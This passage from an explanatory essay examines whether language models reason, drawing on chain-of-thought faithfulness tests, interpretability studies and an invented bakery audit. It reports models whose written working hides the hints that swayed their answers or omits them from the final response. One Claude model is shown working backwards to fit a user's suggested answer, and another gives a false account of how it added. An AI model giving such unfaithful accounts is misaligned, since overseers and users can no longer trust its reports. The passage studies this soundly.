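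A step may be part of the reasoning even if deleting it doesn't change the answer. If a model works out 42 − 5 = 37 and then confirms that 37 + 5 = 42, deleting the second sum won't change the answer, but checking the result was still sensible. If a model solves a problem in two ways, deleting either solution may make no difference, although deleting both would. To rule out such cases, a tester has to remove steps in combination as well as one at a time.

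The same problem affects claims about a model's changes of mind. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 highlighted an "aha" moment, in which the model wrote that word partway through a solution as if it had suddenly realised something. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) objects that this assumes the word means the same in the model's text as it does to a reader. A tester could delete the "aha" and the correction that follows it, let the model continue, and see whether it returns to its earlier answer. If the model makes the correction anyway, the word did not cause it.

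### Training a model on the wrong working

Ordinary language is too vague for a computer to check every step in a long chain of thought. Valmeekam and colleagues avoided this problem by training small networks from scratch to find the shortest path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The networks learned from examples of a standard search method called A*. At each step, A* explores the square with the smallest total of distance travelled so far and estimated distance to the goal. The estimate is the number of squares across plus the number up or down, ignoring walls. The examples recorded each square as A* explored it, so a program could check every line of a network's written working as well as its final path.

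Networks trained on correct working sometimes wrote invalid working and still found a correct path through a maze. Valmeekam and colleagues then trained other networks on mazes paired with their correct paths but with working from a different maze. These networks did about as well as those trained on correct working, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Further training that rewarded correct paths made the networks more accurate but didn't make their working more valid.

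*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) concludes from studies like this that we shouldn't call the text reasoning or thought. It argues that if the text were doing the reasoning, models couldn't improve by learning from meaningless text. It also reports that accuracy is high when the working in the training data is all correct or all swapped, and dips only when the two are mixed. This suggests that the networks benefit from a consistent pattern, whatever it means.

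The maze experiment is strong evidence that a model can reach a right answer without meaningful working, but it doesn't show that such working has no effect in a model that learned from it. A network trained only on irrelevant working had to find the path some other way, presumably through calculations it didn't write down, but one trained on correct working might use it. Lanham and colleagues' model did use its text for algebra, since changing a number in it changed the answer.

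### Planting a hint

To test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful, an experimenter can ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it. The experimenter then checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that features such as an expert's suggested answer could sway models that never mentioned them. Researchers at Anthropic applied it to two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that when hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39 per cent.

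Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints included the opinion of a Stanford professor, a claim that the model had previously chosen a certain answer, and an answer supposedly taken from the answer key without permission. The hints changed the models' answers 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chains of thought acknowledged the hints. The rate ranged from 40 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful than smaller ones.

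Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79 per cent of the time, the professor 54 per cent and their own supposed earlier answer 36 per cent. They seem more likely to mention a hint that involves breaking the rules than one that relies on social pressure.

These percentages depend heavily on how the responses are judged. Young also used a second method, which searched the text for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models. This raised the acknowledgement rate for hints from the professor from 54 to 97 per cent. A keyword search counts a mention of the professor's opinion even when the chain of thought doesn't present that opinion as the reason for the answer. The wording of the hints also matters. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75 per cent of Young's hints, compared with 39 per cent in Anthropic's test, partly because Young's hints were more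 explicit. Researchers can use the test to compare models under the same conditions, but not to establish a fixed rate of honesty for a model.

Some of the switches may also have been coincidences. If a model is undecided between two answers, almost any extra sentence might tip it towards one of them. Adding a harmless sentence to some questions would show how often this happens.

A model's final response may leave out what a faithful chain of thought discloses. In a rougher keyword count, about 88 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 29 per cent of the final responses did. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its responses. Young describes this as suppression, but a response to a multiple-choice question may omit the hint simply because it is short. In either case, a user who sees only the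 response cannot tell that the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

Outsiders can't run the full test on the leading commercial models, because their developers don't publish the raw text. Quanta reports that after OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem, the company released a summary of its chain of thought, which two experts rewrote with the help of another model. Sébastien Bubeck, however, said that anyone could read the chain of thought. Such a summary may explain the proof very well, but it is poor evidence of how the model found it.

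A model's written reasoning can also influence its answer without the model disclosing it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' chains of thought. Without an inserted thought, DeepSeek-R1 included the expected item in 99.7 per cent of its responses. This fell to 44 per cent when the inserted reason was plausible and 26 per cent when it was extreme. The model disclosed the plausible reasons 35 per cent of the time and the extreme ones 5 per cent of the time.

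Unfaithful text is unsurprising given how developers train these models. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta he doubts that the usual training gives models any incentive to write faithful chains of thought. If the reward depends only on the answer, a model gets the same reward for a given answer whether its explanation is accurate or misleading.

### Why writing something down might help

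Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval explains how intermediate text could improve a model's answers without describing how the model found them. He compares producing this text to mumbling to jog your memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they bring back something useful. On this view, the text makes the model more likely to produce a suitable continuation, drawing on the many worked solutions in its training data. Readable sentences may do this well, but fragments of other languages or even dots might too.

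Another explanation is that the text works as a notepad. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each piece of text, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence for each piece. Suppose each of a thousand numbered boxes contains the number of another box, and the task is to start at box 7 and follow the numbers 300 times. Finding each box requires first finding the one before it. A fixed number of layers isn't expected to be enough for arbitrarily long routes, but a model that writes down each box number needs to do only one short step at a time.

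William Merrill, who also worked on the 2024 filler-dot paper, and Ashish Sabharwal developed this idea mathematically. According to *Measuring AI Reasoning*, they showed that an idealised transformer can perform the same computation as a Turing machine if it can write as many pieces of intermediate text as the machine takes steps. Without intermediate text, it can solve only a much narrower class of problems, thought to exclude general search. Dots can't replace the notepad for a long route because a dot is the same whichever box the network has reached. They let the network do more calculations in parallel, but not pass a result from one step to the next.

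The two explanations make different predictions. If the text is a notepad, changing a box number halfway through should send the model along a different route, to the exact box the rule now gives. Deleting the text should do little harm on short routes but ruin long ones, and the model should write more as routes get longer. If the text only jogs the model's memory, changing one number should often make no difference, and the model should often give right answers after writing invalid text. How familiar a problem is should matter more than how many steps it takes.

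The maze experiment fits Kambhampati's predictions better. The networks often wrote invalid working before a correct path, and the length of the working had little to do with how hard the maze was. These findings are compatible with Merrill and Sabharwal's result, which is about problems that can grow without limit and so allows a network to solve mazes of a fixed size without a notepad. Their result also describes what a transformer could do with the text, not what training will lead it to do.

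Other evidence better fits the idea that models use the text as a notepad. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, the experimenters altered earlier totals, and reasoning models correctly calculated new totals from the altered ones. Those totals were earlier answers in a conversation, not steps in a chain of thought, but the models had to use them in the same way. Gemini 3.0 Pro also wrote more as its Blocks World plans became more complex. A model may well use text as a notepad for long calculations and as a prompt to memory elsewhere, so a result from one kind of problem may not hold for others.

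### People misreport their reasons too

Kambhampati and colleagues note that people's explanations of their own thinking are often rationalisations. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who in 1977 described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

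This is very close to a planted-hint test, and the shoppers failed it. We conclude only that they were wrong about what influenced this choice, not that they can't reason. The same applies to a model that follows a professor's hint without mentioning it. Relying on an expert's opinion can even be good reasoning, in which case the model's mistake is leaving it out of the explanation.

But people also write things down to work out an answer. When a bookkeeper adds a column of figures on paper, the small 1 she carries above the next column is part of the calculation, not a description of it. If someone changes it to a 2, her total will be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson's finding doesn't make her working less trustworthy, because it concerns explanations people give afterwards. A model's chain of thought can contain both kinds of writing, often in the same paragraph, and they look alike.

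A model can be reasoning even if its chain of thought is unfaithful. For example, a program could add column by column without a mistake and then print "I just guessed". A model can also produce a fluent chain of thought without reasoning, as a lookup-table machine would if it printed perfect working for every sum.

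## Looking for the reasoning inside the model

Process validity depends on how a system gets to its answer, so evidence from inside the system bears on it more directly than answers or explanations do. As text passes through a neural network, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can record them all, but they are hard to interpret because almost none are labeled. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from these numbers what calculation the network performs.

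### Reading a result and changing it

Suppose a model answers the question about the baker's rolls, 7 × 6 − 5, without writing any working. If it multiplies first, something in its activations should represent 42 before anything represents 37. A researcher who finds a candidate pattern for 42 can replace it with the pattern for 48. Subtracting 5 should now give 43. If the model answers 43, it was using the 42. If it still answers 37, either it wasn't using that pattern or it had another way to compute the answer. If it prints nonsense, the replacement probably disrupted the computation.

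Finding the 42 without changing it is much weaker evidence. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a quantity from the activations. Millière and Buckner point out that a successful probe shows the information is present, but not that the model relies on it.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that changing information readable from the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 affected only some of the tasks they set. They showed the model passages in Spanish and could read the word "Spanish" from its activations whatever the task. They then replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue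 the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

### A network that adds by going round a circle

The clearest example of a general rule inside a network comes from a tiny transformer with a single layer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add numbers modulo 113. This addition works like a clock with hours numbered 0 to 112, so 60 + 70 gives 130, which wraps around to 17. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the input indicated that 61 comes after 60.

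Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to place each number on a circle and add the angles. It did this at five different speeds, or frequencies. At frequency *k*, counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle *k* times, so each step turns through an angle of

*w* = 2π*k* ÷ 113

The network first converts the two inputs, *a* and *b*, into the sines and cosines of their angles. It then combines them using identities familiar from school trigonometry:

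cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For each possible answer *c*, it turns back by *c* steps and takes the cosine of the angle that remains:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

If *c* is right, this leads back to the starting point, where the cosine is 1, at every frequency. The network adds up the results for the five frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total. The table shows the calculation for 60 + 70, giving the frequencies equal weight for simplicity.

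| Possible answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The last row shows why one frequency is not enough. At *k* = 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right one, but the other frequencies separate them.

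Finding sines and cosines in the activations only suggests this explanation, so Nanda and colleagues also tested it by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five made them slightly better. When they replaced the activity of 433 of the layer's 512 neurons with the values that a simple trigonometric formula predicted for each, accuracy did not change.

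The match with the formulas is close but imperfect. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. The network can still apply the rule exactly, because the rule concerns whole numbers and small errors in the scores don't matter as long as the right answer scores highest. Voltages in a pocket calculator also vary slightly without changing the result. There are only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so researchers can check them all.

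### When recall gave way to the rule

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose quickly to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. From the outside, the network seems to have suddenly discovered how to add.

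They removed the five frequencies at different points in training and measured how well the network still did on the pairs it had trained on. A network that had memorised those pairs should do almost as well without the frequencies, whereas one that was using the trigonometric method should do much worse.

For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, removing the frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on the training pairs, so those answers were coming increasingly from the general method. Accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor because the memorised answers were interfering. It jumped only over the next 4,600 passes or so, once the network had shed what it had memorised. Weight decay caused this change by steadily shrinking the network's parameters during training, which favours the method that needs smaller ones.

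Test scores alone can therefore mislead people about what a network has learned. The network answered the training pairs correctly at both pass 1,400 and pass 14,000, but it had switched from recalling the answers to using a rule. Around pass 9,000, anyone testing it on new pairs would have concluded that it had learned almost nothing general, although most of the general method was already in place.

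Two networks with perfect scores on the same task may use different methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that later researchers named the method above the "clock" and found that some networks learn an alternative, which they called the "pizza". A network can also run several methods in parallel, so finding one doesn't prove that it is the only one there.

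### Adding with many partial rules

Nobody trained large language models specifically to add, and they seem to have learned something much messier. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models that are now old, including Meta's Llama3-8B, as they completed short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps.

To find the relevant parts of Llama3-8B, they ran it on one sum while replacing the activity of a single part with that part's activity from a different sum. If this changed the answer, the part mattered. They repeated this for each part, and then for individual neurons. The parts they identified accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer. In the later layers, where the model forms the answer, about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

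Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns in the numbers. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when, for example, the first number was even or fell within a certain range. None of them could compute the answer alone, but together they could narrow it down. Suppose one group of neurons raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another raises those below 165, and a third raises those that end in 8. The only number raised by all three is 158, the answer to 226 − 68.

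Switching off all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy fell less on sums that didn't fit. The model could often still get the answer because other patterns also pointed to it.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". The sums the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than the ones it got right, though the researchers had expected fewer. When the model was wrong, the neurons favoured the right answer less strongly, partly because each pattern had gaps. For example, a neuron might respond to most even numbers but not to 226.

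They also looked for a switch to a general method during training, like the one in Nanda's network. The developers of Pythia-6.9B, another of the models, had published copies saved throughout its training. In the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, the heuristics already produced most of the correct answers, and they still did at the end of training, with no general method having replaced them.

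### What to call a bag of heuristics

If the rule is subtraction, Llama3-8B is a reasoning zombie when it answers such problems directly. It usually behaves as if it were subtracting, but it has no mechanism that always derives the answer from the two numbers.

In *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, Lawrence and Maasch accept approximate reasoning only when the system exactly follows a rule for approximating, such as "Round both numbers to the nearest ten, then subtract." Llama's answers fit the description of an approximate reasoner, but its neurons have gaps in their coverage, so the model doesn't apply even its partial rules consistently.

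It might instead reason by unfamiliar rules, but to show this, someone would have to state those rules in advance and use them to predict its answers to new sums. The rule "add up what every neuron contributes and pick the highest score" is too general, since every neural network does that.

Nanda's network also combines partial clues, so doing that isn't the problem. Each of its five frequencies barely distinguishes the right answer from some wrong ones, but trigonometry guarantees that the right answer gets the highest possible score at every frequency, whatever the inputs. Nikankin and colleagues found nothing that would guarantee this for Llama's neurons.

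This conclusion is about four old models doing arithmetic without writing out steps, and it may not extend much further. These models treat every number up to a limit (1,000 in Llama3-8B) as a single symbol, so they can't use column subtraction without first splitting the number into digits. Nikankin and colleagues say that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. There is some evidence for this in small networks: *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work by Quirke and Barez, who found that transformers trained on longer sums handle each digit in a separate stream, with different algorithms for different positions. A reasoning model can also write the sum out, which may let it use a proper method, just as someone who guesses at 226 − 68 in her head may still work it out on paper.

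### Two steps to a capital city

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. Single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for part of the model, made of 30 million units called features. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, the researchers could then graph how the features influenced one another in producing the answer.

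One prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly answered Austin. It could have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. The graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin, which suggested that the model had used the two steps.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested this in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" did not change the Texas features, but the model no longer named a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. As the test with the baker's rolls requires, changing the intermediate result changed the answer to the one that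 the rule gives.

The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model therefore reached Austin by the two-step route and a memorised association at once, and its answer depended on both.

### Addition in Claude, and an answer worked backwards

Claude 3.5 Haiku also used parallel routes to add 36 and 59. One route estimated the total at around 92. Another found only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they gave 95. Loeber had suspected a similar mixture of methods in GPT-4.

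This method could be exact. If the estimate is always within 4 of the true total, the true total is the only number that close to it with the right last digit, so the answer will always be right. But if the estimate is off by 6 for some sums, the answers to those sums will be off by 10. Tracing one sum can't show how accurate the estimate is for all the others.

When asked how it had got 95, the model described adding in columns and carrying the 1, as taught in schools. That method is correct, but it doesn't match what Lindsey and colleagues found inside the model. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, while training had separately shaped how it adds.

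In another case, a user asked for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and mentioned having already got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, then multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The multiplication is correct, so a reader who checked only that step would find no error. Tracing the 0.8 back showed that it depended on the user's answer. The model had in effect divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would give the suggested result. Planted-hint tests can show that a suggestion changed an answer, but this trace also showed where in the working the suggestion entered.

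### Intermediate results in newer models

Gurnee and colleagues extended this approach to Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which are more recent but no longer Anthropic's newest models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activity makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later, on average across a thousand varied prompts. Their tool for detecting these patterns, the Jacobian lens, can show that a word is in some sense available to the model even if the model never writes it.

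For example, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" produces the answer 8, and the lens detects "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Sonnet 4.5 answered 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 two-step questions. The top answer changed to fit the new intermediate result in 54 per cent of trials with Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with each of the other two models.

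Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the pattern for "ant" worked only because it contained a bit of the pattern for "6". If so, swapping the animals should take effect at the same depth in the network as swapping the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, so the model apparently used the animal before it had worked out the number of legs.

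The experimenters also tested whether a single intermediate result could feed into many different operations, as it should if the model has general procedures. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers for the capital, the language and the continent to match. But across 16 operations on countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the experimenters doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. Either the models handle small numbers in some other way, or the lens doesn't capture how the models represent them, so these swaps provide little evidence about arithmetic.

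Another prompt asked Opus 4.5 for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate results, 21 and then 42, rose to the top of the lens's list, followed by the answer, 49. Separate interventions confirmed that the depths at which these numbers appeared mattered to the calculation. The model therefore seems to have worked through the sum in the right order without writing anything down, although this is a single example.

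Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the ten strongest word patterns at each point in the text, except those for words the model was about to output. In the most severe version, Sonnet 4.5 answered almost none of the two-step questions, but it did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. This supports the idea that written text can serve as a notepad, since the model relied less on its internal record when it had a written one.

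### How much the methods leave out

These results come from the cases where the methods worked. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are a biased sample. Even in those examples, they found only a small part of what the model was doing.

The stand-in model is also imperfect. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper that describes the method, reports that the best stand-in for a small 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next piece of text only half the time on a varied set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the two models match exactly, but nobody can interpret these corrections, and part of the reasoning may be hidden in them. The method also takes as given where the model directs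 its attention in the text, so it can trace information from one word to another without explaining why the model moved it, which in some tasks may be most of what needs explaining.

The Jacobian lens also has gaps. In its basic form, it can detect only concepts that correspond to a single piece of text in the model's vocabulary. The patterns it finds account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but for a much larger share of the influence on two-step answers.

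Failed interventions are hard to interpret for the same reason. When a swap doesn't change the answer, the model may have used a memorised association instead, such as one linking Dallas directly to Austin, or the experimenters may have altered the wrong pattern or only part of the intermediate result. A success rate of 70 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often the model reasons.

Outsiders can't check most of this on the models concerned. Anthropic's researchers can see inside Claude because they work for the company that makes it, which also has an interest in how its models appear. Other people can try the methods on models with public parameters. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the AI company Goodfire, applies circuit tracing to a mechanism that was already known, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens. These show that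 the tools are usable on other models, but they can't confirm what happens inside a closed model.

### Whether anyone has seen exact rule application

None of these studies shows a large language model applying a rule exactly. The best evidence shows that Claude models sometimes compute an intermediate result and then use it, which a machine that only recalled answers would not do. But applying a rule exactly means getting every case it covers right, and these experiments trace individual prompts or report success rates well below 100 per cent.

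To show exactness in a large model, researchers would have to specify a rule and a range of inputs, find the mechanism that produces nearly all of the model's answers in that range, and explain why that mechanism can't give a wrong answer. Nanda and colleagues came close because their network had one layer, one task and fewer than 13,000 possible inputs. Adding two twenty-digit numbers involves about 10⁴⁰ possible inputs, and a reasoning model might write hundreds of pieces of text before it answers, each requiring a full pass through the network.

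The lack of such a demonstration is only weak evidence that large models don't apply rules exactly, because present methods would probably miss an exact mechanism. These methods are better at detecting individual failures. One trace showed that Claude had chosen a cosine value to fit the answer it had been given, but traces like the one for Dallas can't show that it never does this, however many are collected.

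## Reaching a verdict, and when one is needed

A sensible first test is the easiest one that could change the verdict. Anyone who can prompt a model can write fresh problems with known answers, change them, make them longer and ask each one several times, with web search and other tools switched off. This might take an afternoon and is enough to expose many reasoning zombies.

Altering a chain of thought requires more access, because the tester has to see the raw text and make the model continue from an edited version. People can do this with open-weight models, but usually not with the leading commercial ones. Intervening on a model's internals requires access to its parameters and specialists who can interpret the results. The model's developer can run all of these tests and also search the training data.

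Testing should stop once no further result would change the decision. If a model fails half of the fresh problems, someone who wanted to use it for such problems knows enough to decide, although a developer might examine the model's internals to find out why it failed. Someone who will check every answer anyway may need only an accuracy figure.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what to expect from five ways of producing answers.

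| How the system gets its answers | Fresh problems | Perturbed problems | Longer problems | Altered chain of thought | Internal intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls them | Fails | Often gives the old answer | Fails | Usually gives the stored answer anyway | Changing an intermediate result has no orderly effect |
| Guesses | Scores at chance | Scores at chance | Scores at chance | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |
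| Uses a shortcut | Succeeds while the shortcut works | Fails when the change breaks the shortcut | Succeeds while the shortcut works | Usually little effect | Changing the cue changes the answer |
| Reasons with slips | Mostly succeeds | Mostly succeeds, with errors unrelated to the change | Accuracy falls at the rate that slips would produce | Usually continues correctly from the altered step, or corrects it | Usually gives the answer that the altered result requires |
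| Applies the rules exactly | Always succeeds | Always succeeds | Always succeeds until it runs out of space | Always continues correctly from the altered step, or corrects it | Always gives the answer that the altered result requires |

One model may get its answers in several of these ways. The models that Xie and colleagues trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles memorised some answers and worked out others. Shortcuts are the hardest explanation to rule out, because a perturbation exposes only the shortcuts it happens to break.

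In the last two columns, success is more informative than failure, because a failed alteration can have other causes.

### An invented audit

Suppose a chain of bakeries wants an open-weight model to keep count of its rolls from staff notes such as "the café sent back 6". Before testing, the auditors specify the rule, which is to add deliveries and returns to the running total and subtract sales and losses. They set the range at 10 to 80 transactions, with numbers up to 999. They also decide that an error counts as a slip if the model usually gets the same problem right when it tries again. The scores in the table are illustrative.

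| Test | Illustrative score | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh problems with 10 transactions | 97 of 100 right | Recalled answers, guessing and exact application |
| The same problems with an irrelevant sentence added or a sale changed to a return | 96 of 100 right | Shortcuts that these changes would break |
| 20 transactions | 94 of 100 right | Shortcuts that work only on very short lists |
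| 40 transactions | 89 of 100 right | Shortcuts that fail on lists of this length |
| 80 transactions | 41 of 100 right | Slips at a constant rate |
| One running total altered in the chain of thought | 46 of 50 continue correctly from the altered total | Text that has no effect on the answer |
| One running total altered inside the model | 28 of 40 give the required answer | Little that the other tests had not |

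Three wrong answers are enough to rule out exact application. To see whether slips could explain them, the auditors work out how often the model gets a single transaction right. Solving 97 per cent of the ten-transaction problems implies a rate of about 99.7 per cent. At that rate, the model should solve about 94 per cent of problems with 20 transactions, 89 per cent with 40 and 78 per cent with 80. The first two predictions fit, but the third is far too high. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because a score of 89 out of 100 at 40 transactions is compatible with a true rate as low as about 81 per cent, and even that would imply about 66 per cent at 80.

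The model gave 20 wrong answers on the fresh problems with up to 40 transactions. The auditors run each of those problems five more times. On 18 of them, the model usually answers correctly. In the other two, the notes mention a baker's dozen, which is 13, and the model counts it as 12 every time, so it is applying a wrong rule rather than making a slip.

The auditors have therefore ruled out recall, guessing and exact application. For lists of up to 40 transactions, apart from baker's dozens, the system may be reasoning with slips or using a shortcut that nobody thought to test. Something else goes wrong at 80 transactions, and the auditors don't know where between 40 and 80 it starts.

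The verdict applies only to counting stock from notes like these, over the tested range. It doesn't extend to planning tomorrow's baking, which needs different rules. The same network may also do other tasks without reasoning, such as recalling the boiling point of sugar syrup or guessing how many customers will come. Even for counting stock, neither "it reasons" nor "it's a zombie" fits every list, because the network reasons on the shorter lists but not on the longest.

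The auditors could have skipped the internal intervention. A success rate of 70 per cent might mean that the model often bypasses the running total or that the auditors often changed the wrong pattern, but neither explanation would affect a decision to use the model only for short lists.

### Evidence tiers

*Measuring AI Reasoning* proposes grading the evidence for a claim that a model reasons. Level 0 evidence consists only of final answers. Researchers should still report the prompt format, the output limit, how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use, since these affect the score. At Level 1, they also publish the model's working but don't test it. At Level 2, they check the steps, preferably with software. A language model following a marking scheme can check them when software can't, but that is weaker evidence.

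The guide defines two scores for Level 2:

step validity rate = the share of steps in each solution that are valid, averaged over all solutions

verified solution rate = the share of solutions in which every step is valid

In the audit, a program can check whether each written total follows from the one before. Suppose the 100 solutions with 40 transactions contain 15 invalid steps out of 4,000. Each of the 11 wrong answers has one invalid step, and two right answers each have two that cancel out. The step validity rate is 99.6 per cent, which makes the model look almost perfect. The verified solution rate, which shows how often someone could rely on the whole working, is only 87 per cent, two points below the accuracy.

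A lookup-table machine that printed perfect working would score 100 per cent on both measures, so the guide recommends two more. One is the intervention faithfulness rate, which is how often changing a step that matters changes the answer as expected. In the audit it is 46 out of 50, or 92 per cent.

The other measure tests whether a model stops at a sensible point. The tester sets several limits on how much the model can write and averages its accuracy across them. If the stock-keeping model scored 0, 22, 89 and 89 per cent with limits of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, its average would be 50 per cent. This score depends on which limits the tester picks, and it rewards systems that answer quickly, so a system that had memorised every answer would score highest. Checking whether the model writes more on harder problems is more informative, and according to the guide, a reasoner should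 also do this.

### The reporting checklist

Lawrence and Maasch offer a 23-item checklist for researchers who publish on AI reasoning. In the first group of items, researchers give a definition suited to the task. The auditors can supply most of this, since the evidence is the staff notes, the beliefs are the running totals, and the model stores both in the text it has read and written. They can't supply the details of a mechanism that applies the rules exactly, because they haven't found one.

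The second group covers validity, including whether each new belief can be proved to come from applying the rules exactly, where the rules came from, and how errors might arise. Authors who have no proof should offer a hypothesis, and those who can't guarantee validity should say so, justify it, and provide rigorous test results. The audit can meet these requirements by reporting that the model learned its rules from data, makes about three errors per thousand transactions, and miscounts baker's dozens.

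The remaining items cover whether the tests measure what they claim to measure, whether they assess the process as well as the output, and whether the definition the system meets is good enough for its intended use. Authors should also disclose possible harms and avoid misleading claims in titles and marketing. The bakery's advertisement, "Our AI reasons about your stock", would fail that item unless it also mentioned the limit on length.

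The audit would count as Level 2 evidence with a measure of faithfulness, which is nearly the strongest kind that *Measuring AI Reasoning* describes. But Lawrence and Maasch's definition requires every rule to be applied exactly every time, and they recommend against using the word "reasoning" for processes that don't meet this standard. They would presumably call the stock-keeper an emulation of a reasoner, even if its records were complete. This seems too harsh for its slips, which it usually avoids on another try, but fair for its treatment of baker's dozens.

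Lawrence and Maasch are more lenient in another respect. *Measuring AI Reasoning* defines reasoning as a search in which intermediate results determine both the next step and when to stop. Adding up a list hardly qualifies, because the list fixes the order of the steps and where they end. Lawrence and Maasch would count it as reasoning when a pocket calculator does it. The auditors could choose a different task that meets both definitions, such as ordering more rolls whenever the stock falls below 50 and stopping when the budget runs out.

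The two also disagree about what to examine. *Measuring AI Reasoning* treats written steps as the best available evidence and their unfaithfulness as a problem to measure and reduce. Lawrence and Maasch hold that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy explanation, and their checklist includes whether anything guarantees that it reflects the internal process. The stock-keeper has no such guarantee, though the 46 successful alterations are good evidence that the written totals matter.

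### When a verifier makes the verdict unnecessary

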